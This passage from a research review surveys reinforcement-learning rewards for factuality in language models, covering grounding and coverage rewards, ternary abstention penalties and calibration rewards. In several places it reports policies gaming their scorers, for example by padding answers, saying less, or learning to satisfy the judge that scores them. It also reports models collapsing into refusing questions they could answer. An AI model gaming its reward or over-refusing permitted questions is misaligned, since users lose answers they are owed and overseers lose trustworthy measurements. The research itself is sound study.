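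Some of the DeepSeek figures are inconsistent. The grounding-only run and the proxy run appear to be swapped between the main results and the breakdown by benchmark. The two runs scored similarly, at about 50% clean answers and 16% to 22% coverage, so the swap doesn't affect the conclusion. For the run with all three terms, the main results give 38.2% clean answers, but the breakdown averages 45.1%.

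A larger problem is that the untrained Qwen model may have been tested under different conditions on one of the four sets, which asks for biographies without supplying a document. It covered 39% of the checklist points there, while its five trained versions and the untrained DeepSeek model covered only 4% to 5%. Five different rewards are unlikely to have erased the same knowledge. If this set is excluded, training on grounding alone lowers Qwen's average coverage from 48% to 43%, instead of from 46% to 33%. A pure grounding reward may therefore reduce coverage much less than the main figures suggest, at least for Qwen.

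Coverage is also a narrow measure of general quality. The coverage judge had no instruction to lower its score for false statements, whereas a judge of overall quality might do so without being asked. Hallucination was therefore less likely to fall without a separate factuality term in this experiment than it would have been with an ordinary quality judge.

### More claims, or less reliable claims?

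Coverage training cut Qwen's share of clean answers from 21.4% to 9.7%, while the number of claims per answer rose from 16 to 36. A single unsupported sentence makes an answer fail, so, as with InstructGPT's longer answers, the extra claims alone could cause a fall of this size, even if each claim were as likely to be supported as before. If claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of support, 44% of answers are clean at 16 claims and 16% at 36.

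The training curves fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues report that, under every reward they plotted, the support rate per claim changed much less than the share of clean answers or the coverage score. So their results do not establish that the coverage reward made individual claims less reliable.

The same calculation can test the gains from grounding. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a document with each prompt, the untrained Qwen model made 9.7 claims per answer, and the Gemini judge rated 45.7% of its answers clean. Under the independence assumption, that implies each claim had a 92.2% chance of being supported. The table lists the clean share expected for each trained version, calculated from this rate and that version's number of claims.

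| Reward | Claims | Clean answers predicted from claim count (%) | Clean answers observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only | 4.6 | 69 | 85.5 |
| Grounding and coverage | 14.0 | 32 | 63.7 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 15.5 | 29 | 60.8 |
| Coverage only | 28.5 | 10 | 27.1 |

Training with the grounding reward alone raised the share of clean answers by about 40 percentage points, but the answers also made fewer claims, which could account for 23 of those points. The two combined rewards give better evidence that grounding improves the claims themselves, because both led to more claims and more clean answers than the untrained model. Adding claims can't make an answer cleaner unless the claims' reliability also changes.

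Even the coverage-only version produced more error-free answers than predicted, but this doesn't necessarily mean its claims became more reliable. Errors may cluster in certain answers, which would leave more long answers error-free than the formula predicts. The two judges also disagree on whether biographies written with a document at hand exceeded the prediction. After coverage training, Gemini found 0.5% of these biographies error-free, against a predicted 1.6%, while GPT-OSS found 6.1%, against a predicted 0.3%.

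The number of errors in an answer matters to readers, as well as the error rate. If the error rate stays the same, an answer with twice as many claims contains twice as many errors. A coverage reward can therefore expose readers to more false statements without making the model less accurate.

Another weakness is that the study used the same judging instructions for training and evaluation. The policies may have learned the standards in those instructions as well as how to support their claims. Averaging two judge models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

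### A quality judge against a fact-checker

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained one run on an ordinary quality judge, which is the most direct test of whether training for general quality also reduces hallucination. They measured the share of claims that were incorrect, which doesn't automatically rise when a model makes more claims.

Their own reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), works as follows.

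1. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each prompt by searching for the content of a reference answer.
2. The policy writes eight responses to the prompt.
3. A keyword search picks the eight passages from the stored pages that best match each response.
4. Qwen3-32B reads the response with those passages and looks for contradictions.
5. The response gets 1 if it contradicts none of them and 0 if it contradicts any.

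Checking the whole response in one pass is two to four times faster than extracting its claims and checking them one by one. Only the KL penalty discourages brief or vague answers, which are the easiest way to avoid a contradiction.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests that call for facts. For comparison, they used GRPO with two other rewards: the judge's quality rating, and VeriScore, a continuous score based on the share of supported claims. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on each prompt's most factual response, and DPO on pairs of more and less factual responses. For evaluation, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked them. The training check used different models.

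The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first four columns show the percentage of incorrect claims or answers, so lower is better, while higher is better on AlpacaEval. WildHallucination asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them rare.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Long-form average | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
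| Supervised | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| RL, quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues give two starting rates for long answers, 76.2% on biographies alone and 61.9% averaged across biographies and WildHallucination. Binary RAR lowers the biography rate to 45.8% and the average to 37.5%.

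With the quality judge, the share of incorrect claims in long answers rose by 0.7 to 4.2 points across both model sizes and both long-form tests. On short questions, wrong answers fell by 1.1 to 2.4 points in all four comparisons. The results have no confidence intervals, so any one of these differences could be noise. Together, they are good evidence that this quality reward didn't greatly reduce fabrication, but only weak evidence that it caused more.

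An example from the paper suggests why. When the researchers corrected a factual error in a response, its score rose by only 0.1 on the quality judge's ten-point scale. With a deduction that small, most guesses that make an answer look fuller are worth adding.

However, the quality reward did a poor job of improving quality. It barely changed the AlpacaEval score, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 87.2 to 82.2 and Qwen3-4B's from 86.1 to 74.3. Qwen3-8B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 92.8 to 88.1. So the experiment gives reason to doubt that a quality reward from a mediocre judge will reduce hallucination without a separate factuality term. A stronger judge would penalise errors more reliably, and such judges seem to exist, since frontier models detected worsening factual accuracy in Mahmoud and colleagues'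 rubric experiments.

Binary RAR had no such side effects. Qwen3-8B's average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2. With VeriScore, it fell to 59.6, mostly because of a lower AlpacaEval score. To limit this decline, the VeriScore run was stopped after 1,000 steps, about half as many as the other reinforcement learning runs. More training might have reduced hallucination further, but it would probably also have lowered quality further.

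The VeriScore result may also understate what a continuous reward can do. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses both rewards as baselines, describes a VeriScore reward with detail and relevance terms to prevent overly short answers. If Chen, Asai and colleagues left those terms out, that could explain part of the drop in quality.

They also tested three intermediate designs: VeriScore turned into a yes-or-no reward with a 50% threshold, the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and a 0–10 factuality rating from the same verifier. All three preserved quality less well than Binary RAR. This suggests that judging the whole response for contradictions matters, as well as making the reward binary.

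The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. In an ablation, a coefficient of 0.001 let the policy earn the reward with short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. But the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and lost little on AlpacaEval, so the right strength seems to depend on the model.

On short questions, the improvement came from abstaining. After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When prompted to guess anyway, the model got 20.6% right, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. Training had made it better at withholding answers it would have got wrong, without teaching it new facts.

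The experiment shows that a factuality reward (Binary RAR) with a KL penalty reduces fabrication more than this quality judge does. No run combined the two rewards, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding the factuality reward to the judge's score.

### Removing the term from a mixed reward

An older experiment did start from a mixed reward and remove the factuality part. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. Human workers marked three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind and ran PPO with a weighted sum of the three, giving factuality a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.3 each.

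Before reinforcement learning, the factuality reward model detected no error in 73.5% of the sentences. Training with all three rewards raised this share to 82.5%, while training without the factuality reward lowered it to 64.0%. Making more claims can't explain this decline, because the answers became about a fifth shorter.

The researchers trace it to competition between the rewards. The relevance reward discouraged any text that didn't answer the question directly. Without the factuality reward to balance it, the policy gave direct answers and stopped drawing on the passages, which led to many hallucinations. In human-labelled data, more than 80% of factual errors occurred in direct answers rather than in the surrounding background information.

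The weakness of this ablation is that the factuality reward model used to train one policy also scored both policies, and it was correct on only 77.8% of sentences. It erred most often on sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it, so a policy that quoted less might have looked less factual than it was.

The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for emergence. Another policy was trained on a single reward model that predicted the workers' overall preferences between answers. On the test set, training raised the share of sentences without detected errors from 74.9% to 78.1%, nearly half the improvement from the three separate rewards, which reached 81.6%. It did so even though the reward model predicted the workers' preferences correctly only 57.2% of the time. Human evaluators also found far fewer factual errors than before training.

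That score still contained a factuality signal, because the workers could read the passages and were told to base their preferences on every error they found. The result suggests that a general reward can reduce fabrication when the people who supply the preferences have the evidence and look for errors, and that a dedicated term reduces it further.

### When the reward already checks the answer

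A reward can also score correct conclusions without checking whether the evidence supports them. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, tested this case with heart diagnoses. Their models read the notes of an intensive-care patient, listed five possible diagnoses and explained each one. The reward was

$$R = R_{format} + R_{correct} + 2R_{ground} .$$

$R_{format}$ checks that the output has the right structure, and $R_{correct}$ is the share of the top three diagnoses that match the patient's record. For $R_{ground}$, a separate language model compares the explanation with each section of the notes separately. Each section's score is the estimated probability that it supports the explanation minus the estimated probability that it contradicts the explanation. $R_{ground}$ is the score furthest from zero, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

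The ablation removed $R_{ground}$ and kept the other two terms. The support score in the table is support minus contradiction, averaged across all sections, and ranges from −1 to 1. Accuracy is an F1 score for the top three diagnoses, which combines the share that are correct with the share of the patient's conditions they include.

| Model | Support: untrained → without $R_{ground}$ → with it | Accuracy: untrained → without $R_{ground}$ → with it |
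|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.453 → 0.564 → 0.770 | 0.370 → 0.575 → 0.545 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.343 → 0.394 → 0.540 | 0.442 → 0.497 → 0.468 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.215 → 0.258 → 0.380 | 0.465 → 0.542 → 0.493 |

Rewarding correct diagnoses without a grounding term made the explanations somewhat better supported, accounting for between a quarter and about a third of the total improvement. Adding the grounding term produced the rest but lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These figures show how much support improves when the reward is for correct answers rather than general quality.

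The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same model computed $R_{ground}$ and measured support. Tamo and colleagues therefore compared trained and untrained models again with an independent evaluator. They define a hallucination as a wrong diagnosis whose explanation the notes contradict. Hallucinations fell from 11.6% to 2.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's predictions when the original model scored them, but the independent evaluator measured drops of only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points across five models. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the independent evaluator found smaller changes because it lacked biomedical training. The policies may also have learned to satisfy the original scorer, in which case the grounding term's true benefit is smaller than the ablation suggests.

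## How should a reward treat "I don't know"?

KnowRL and Binary RAR both reduce wrong answers on short questions mainly by teaching models to abstain. A correctness reward discourages abstaining because it gives no reward for it. A ternary reward scores the three outcomes separately, usually with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses λ. This is about the simplest factuality term for short questions, since it only adds a penalty for wrong answers to a correctness reward.

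### How sure should the model be before it answers?

If the policy's answer to a question has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to classify. With λ = 0 any guess is worth making. With λ = 1 the policy should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, with λ = 4 when it is at least 80% sure, and with λ = 9 when it is at least 90% sure.

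The same reasoning covers rewards on other scales. If a right answer earns $r_c$, an abstention $r_a$ and a wrong answer $r_w$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above a threshold of two thirds. Binary RAR gives 1 to any response that contradicts no evidence, so an abstention earns as much as a right answer and the threshold is 1. A policy optimized for that reward alone would gain nothing by answering questions it wasn't certain about.

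### Abstentions inside a GRPO group

Under Chow's rule, we can work out which choice earns more, but the policy has to learn this from sampled groups. Suppose it gives eight responses about the year of Ilse Marden's medal, of which one is correct, four are wrong and three are abstentions. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are as follows.

| Error penalty | Correct answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer |
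|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| λ = 1 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

With λ = 1 the update encourages abstaining, though less than it encourages the correct year.

Now suppose the eight responses are five wrong answers and three abstentions. Without a penalty, every response scores 0 and the policy learns nothing. With λ = 1, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong answer gets −0.375. A ternary reward matters most in this case, because the policy should decline questions it never gets right.

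An abstention has a positive advantage only when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. If four responses were correct, one was wrong and three were abstentions, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.375 at λ = 1. A single fixed reward can therefore teach the policy to answer some questions and decline others.

### Two rewards on the same models

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO under two rewards. The ternary reward used λ = 1. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which has the same effect as 1 and 0 once GRPO has rescaled the rewards within each group. They tested the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers from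 the paper's ICML 2026 version. Each abstention figure is 100 minus the other two.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 |
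| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 14.9 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention. In three of the four settings, it raised the share of wrong answers above the untrained model's, even though it also raised accuracy. The ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half in all four settings, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the binary reward.

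Abstentions in the ternary run were selective. With documents, Llama's abstention rate was about 37 percentage points higher than in the binary run. Random abstentions would have lowered accuracy by about 19 points, since about half the answers in the binary run were right, but accuracy fell by only 7.8 points.

The abstract's main figures are for Llama with documents on CRAG, one of the four sets, where wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and "truthfulness" rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. Accuracy also rose there, from 48.8% to 56.6%. The truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The ternary reward trains for exactly this score, so the separate rates are more informative. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, the ternary models gave more wrong answers than right ones in all four settings, so they would have scored slightly higher on their training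 reward by always abstaining.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which inhabitants always lie and which always tell the truth. All runs used the same data and nearly the same settings.

| λ | Threshold | Behaviour after training |
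|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstentions |
| 1 | 0.50 | Under 2% wrong; abstains on about 10% of easier and 60% of harder puzzles |
| 10 | 0.91 | Under 1% wrong; abstains on about 10% of easier and over 95% of harder puzzles |
| 20 | 0.95 | Abstains on everything |

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. Raising λ to 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but correct answers fell to about 63%, a loss of about seven correct answers for each additional wrong answer avoided.

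Stating the penalty in the prompt did not replace training. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. Those models are now more than a generation old, so newer ones may respond better.

An abstention can also trigger another attempt. Asking the λ = 1 model again when it abstained on a logic puzzle raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Passing each unanswered puzzle from the most cautious model down to the least cautious reached 88.1% accuracy, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

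### Why training can end in constant abstention

The run with λ = 20 learned to decline every puzzle, including ones it could solve. This can also happen at much lower penalties. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short factual questions. They found that static ternary rewards often made abstention rise rapidly early in training, sometimes until the model abstained on every question.

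They traced this to the mix of responses in each group. Among groups that mixed abstentions with answers, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers, like the second Marden group. In such a group, any reward that scores abstaining above an error pushes the policy towards abstaining. Early in training, these groups outnumber the ones that push the other way, and the policy starts to abstain even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

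Their method, also called KARL, trains in two stages and bases the reward on the group of responses. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while abstentions and errors both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors get −1.

1. Part of the data uses a plain correctness reward, under which groups of errors and abstentions produce no update. The rest uses the group-dependent reward, so the policy keeps the ability to abstain.
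2. All the data uses the group-dependent reward, which turns errors that have survived the first stage into abstentions.

The table gives Llama's results, again as percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The models were trained on Natural Questions, and BioASQ tests biomedical knowledge.

| Reward | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
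| Binary | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0.0 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 |
| Static ternary | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the static reward on all three sets, but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, its rate of correct answers was 7.8 points higher and its rate of wrong answers 5.2 points higher, which is an improvement if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On BioASQ, that threshold is about 3.4 times.

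KARL's extra errors come from its rule for what the policy "knows". If the policy gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight answers will contain at least one correct one about 57% of the time. In those groups, abstaining scores the same as an error, so the reward encourages a guess that is wrong nine times in ten.

### Starting accuracy and the size of the penalty

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They always gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen3-4B on about 71%. The thresholds below come from the general formula.

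| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the threshold passed its starting accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold tested, and it kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, but the pattern suggests an explanation. If a model's answers lose points on average, always abstaining scores better than always answering, so a policy that is still poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones will tend to abstain more and more.

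A model that almost never abstains before training can also fail to learn to abstain, because GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produces. On open-ended mathematics, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite declined 0.03% of problems before training and none after it. Jha and colleagues then added supervised training in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With a lower abstention reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of problems. Its rate of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower than after reinforcement learning alone, but its rate of correct answers was 31 points lower.

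### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse

The KL penalty should hold a policy near its starting model, which answers almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it can fail. They model the choice as a gate, in which the policy answers with probability $\sigma(v)$ for some adjustable number $v$. If an answer to the question is right with probability $q$, training pushes $v$ with a force of

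$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The first part of the bracket, $(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$, is the expected score for answering, and the last part is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting value $v_0$. The factor in front multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the policy answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The reward and the KL penalty therefore both have much less effect on a policy that rarely answers.

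If each question had its own gate, this would do little harm, because the gate for a question worth answering would move towards answering. But in a language model the questions share parameters, so when answering everything loses points on average, the questions the model gets wrong can also make it less likely to answer the ones it gets right. A developer watching the average reward would miss the damage, because the reward would improve. With λ = 4 and half of all answers correct, a policy that always answers averages −1.5 and one that always abstains averages 0.

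GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Once answers are rare, a typical mixed group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions. The lone answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. The policy then trains as if λ were 1, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. With λ set to 4.5, the threshold should be 0.82, so the update encourages answers between 50% and 82% confidence that the designer wanted to suppress.

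Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward scores both, so the model can't avoid being scored by abstaining. Software later hides any answer whose reported confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

The proof covers simplified policies, and an ordinary transformer doesn't meet all of its assumptions, so the experiments on real models matter more. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. Training on confidence reports raised coverage, accuracy and calibration. The only run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered from this collapse, as the theory allows.

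### A threshold that moves during training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether a model's accuracy before training predicts when it will stop answering. Setting Chow's threshold equal to the starting accuracy $p$ gives a predicted critical penalty of

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. Of the problems it answered, the model got 70.1% right, so $\lambda^* = 2.34$. Each run lasted 100 steps and did not divide by the standard deviation.

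| Penalty | Runs | Result on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25\lambda^*$ | 2 | Abstains on 1% and 3% |
| $0.8\lambda^*$ | 1 | Abstains on 3% |
| $1.25\lambda^*$ | 1 | Answers 94% |
| $4\lambda^*$ | 2 | Abstains on at least 99% |

The model abstained 2% of the time before training, so penalties below $\lambda^*$ changed little. At four times $\lambda^*$, the model stopped answering during training, even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts beforehand.

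The run at $1.25\lambda^*$ was predicted to collapse, but it survived because the model got better at mathematics as it trained. The largest penalty the model can train under without collapsing rises with its accuracy, from 2.34 at 70.1% to about 3.8 at 79%, which the runs with the lowest penalty reached. A penalty of $1.25\lambda^*$ requires an accuracy of about 75%, and the model passed this within 40 steps. At $4\lambda^*$ the model needed 90% and reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering.

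Under a harsh penalty, the policy has to improve before it stops attempting problems, because it learns from attempts and the penalty makes them rarer. This could explain why the model recovered in the Reinforced Hesitation runs at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20. At λ = 10, abstention on easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300.

A separate logic task, with its own predicted threshold, supports this account. The model could either give an unchecked verdict for a guaranteed reward or attempt an answer that a program would check. Control runs rewarded attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so improving at the task did not increase the reward. Nine pairs of runs were on the side of the threshold where the model was predicted to stop attempting answers. In five of those pairs, the run with the real checker kept attempting answers or started again,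 while all nine control runs stopped.

The practical advice is to train with a lenient reward first and make it stricter once accuracy has risen. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule only on the logic task, but KARL's two stages follow much the same idea. The schedule should help less with obscure facts, because a model can't learn someone's birthday by practising the way it can improve at arithmetic.

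Most of the mathematics results depend on one small model, and the two penalties closest to $\lambda^*$ were each tested in a single run. In the surviving run, an appropriate penalty kept the model answering but did not make it much better at recognising its own mistakes. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

### Agents that search before answering

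A search agent is a model that looks things up over several steps before it replies. Early in training it may rarely find the right answer, so it can earn more reward by refusing than by answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. When that amount was 0.05, answering was worthwhile above a 5% chance of success, but the agent learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. With no reward for refusing, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly.

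After the model learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model, a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 instead produced 48.8% correct answers and 23.9% refusals. The risk of collapse again depended on how often the model succeeded at the start of reinforcement learning.

Their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), sets the refusal reward separately for each question. It first estimates the probability $p_i$ that the agent will answer question $i$ correctly, and then starts from

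$$r_{refuse} = 1 - p_i^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" setting. At $\gamma = 1$, answering is better than refusing when the agent is right more than half the time. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the threshold drops to about 25%. During training, the refusal reward falls when the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict and rises when it refuses less often.

With the refusal reward adjusted to each question, $\gamma = 0.2$ and the imitation stage, the agent got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong, and refused 19.2%. With a fixed refusal reward of 0.2, it got about the same share wrong, 27.3%, but 4 points fewer right. With no refusal reward, it got 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. So adjusting the reward to the question recovered most of the accuracy lost with a fixed reward.

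Adding unanswerable questions to the training data is the remedy for the hallucination tax in mathematics, but it was unreliable for these agents. When such questions made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the agent that had first learned by imitation refused 1.8%.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed RLCR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which adds a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is, to the correctness reward. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

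$$R = Y - (Y-c)^2 .$$

Under RLCR, an answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. If the true probability of being right is $p$, reporting a confidence of $c = p$ gives the highest average reward, $p^2$. The policy therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting an accurate confidence. PPO-C, the repair for overconfident reward models, also rewarded confidence on good answers, but it judged answers by the reward model's preference, while RLCR checks them against the known answer.

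A reader who wants only reliable answers still needs a rule for hiding the doubtful ones. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, build the rule into the model. The prompt states a target $t$, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Setting $\lambda = t/(1-t)$ in the reward gives the right threshold, but an earlier attempt with this reward produced a model that behaved the same at every target.

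He and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. In the group with five wrong answers and three abstentions, dividing gives each abstention +1.29 and each error −0.77 for any positive λ. Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore produce the same update, so the policy can't learn from such a group to treat them differently. Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve the difference, and those were rare.

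Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Penalties can then be very large, since a target of 0.99 means λ = 99, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for high targets during training, which leaves the threshold unchanged. By the end, with a target of 0.9, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9.

Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% minimum set by the 0.9 target.

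RLEC was about as well calibrated as RLCR at 4 billion parameters and less overconfident at 30 billion. Mohamadi and colleagues report that Reinforced Hesitation beat an RLCR-style model when errors were penalized and matched it otherwise. In both comparisons, the researchers tested their own method against someone else's.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with a requested threshold $\tau$ in the prompt and a reward of $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They compared four versions of the training, with three runs each. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, and the share fell about as much in a version whose reward ignored the threshold. None of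 the differences between versions was consistent across runs.

Their training already left out the division by the standard deviation, so removing that step isn't always enough. They point out that if every response in a group answers instead of saying "I don't know", changing $\tau$ shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average cancels the shift. Their training was also short, at 252 updates on 504 questions.

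Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate selector. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to predict whether a given answer was correct. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, no method scored higher than always abstaining. Grading by exact match makes every method look worse than it is. A partial human review found that 40 of 150 sampled responses were correct but had been marked wrong.

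### Answers with many claims

These experiments used questions with a known answer, and Bottman and Oblomkov say their threshold is untested on open-ended tasks. Chow's rule also applies to these tasks if the reward gives each supported claim +1 and each unsupported one −λ, much as Kang and colleagues' reward did for biographies. Leaving a claim out then counts as abstaining.

Applying the ternary reward to the whole response works badly. An answer with 16 claims, each 95% likely to be right, is free of errors only 44% of the time, so at λ = 1 the policy would get a higher expected reward by refusing, even though nearly all of its claims would be true.

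Scoring by claim avoids this but rewards padding again. Among the Marden biographies, the full answer has six supported claims and two unsupported ones, so it scores $6 - 2\lambda$, and the short answer scores 2. The full answer scores higher than the short one when λ is below 2. The padded answer scores 10 whatever the value of λ. A short question doesn't have this problem, because the policy can't earn more by also answering other questions.

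The findings about GRPO's arithmetic only partly apply to scores summed over many claims. These scores take many values, so groups with only two reward levels should be uncommon, and dividing by the standard deviation is less likely to erase the penalty. A milder collapse is still possible. If a model's claims about obscure people are right less often than the threshold requires, dropping them all scores better than keeping them all, and answers could shrink to a few safe sentences. Binary RAR's policy did something similar in the ablation with a weak KL penalty. A shortened biography is harder to notice than a refusal, because the reader can't see which claims the model left out.

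## How are factuality rewards gamed, and what do they cost?

A reward for truth in long answers depends on software that labels claims as true or false. Training reinforces whatever the software scores highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes. Researchers have seen models raise their factuality scores by saying less and by stating true but irrelevant facts. There is less evidence that models raise their scores by making claims too vague to check.

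### From a response to a score

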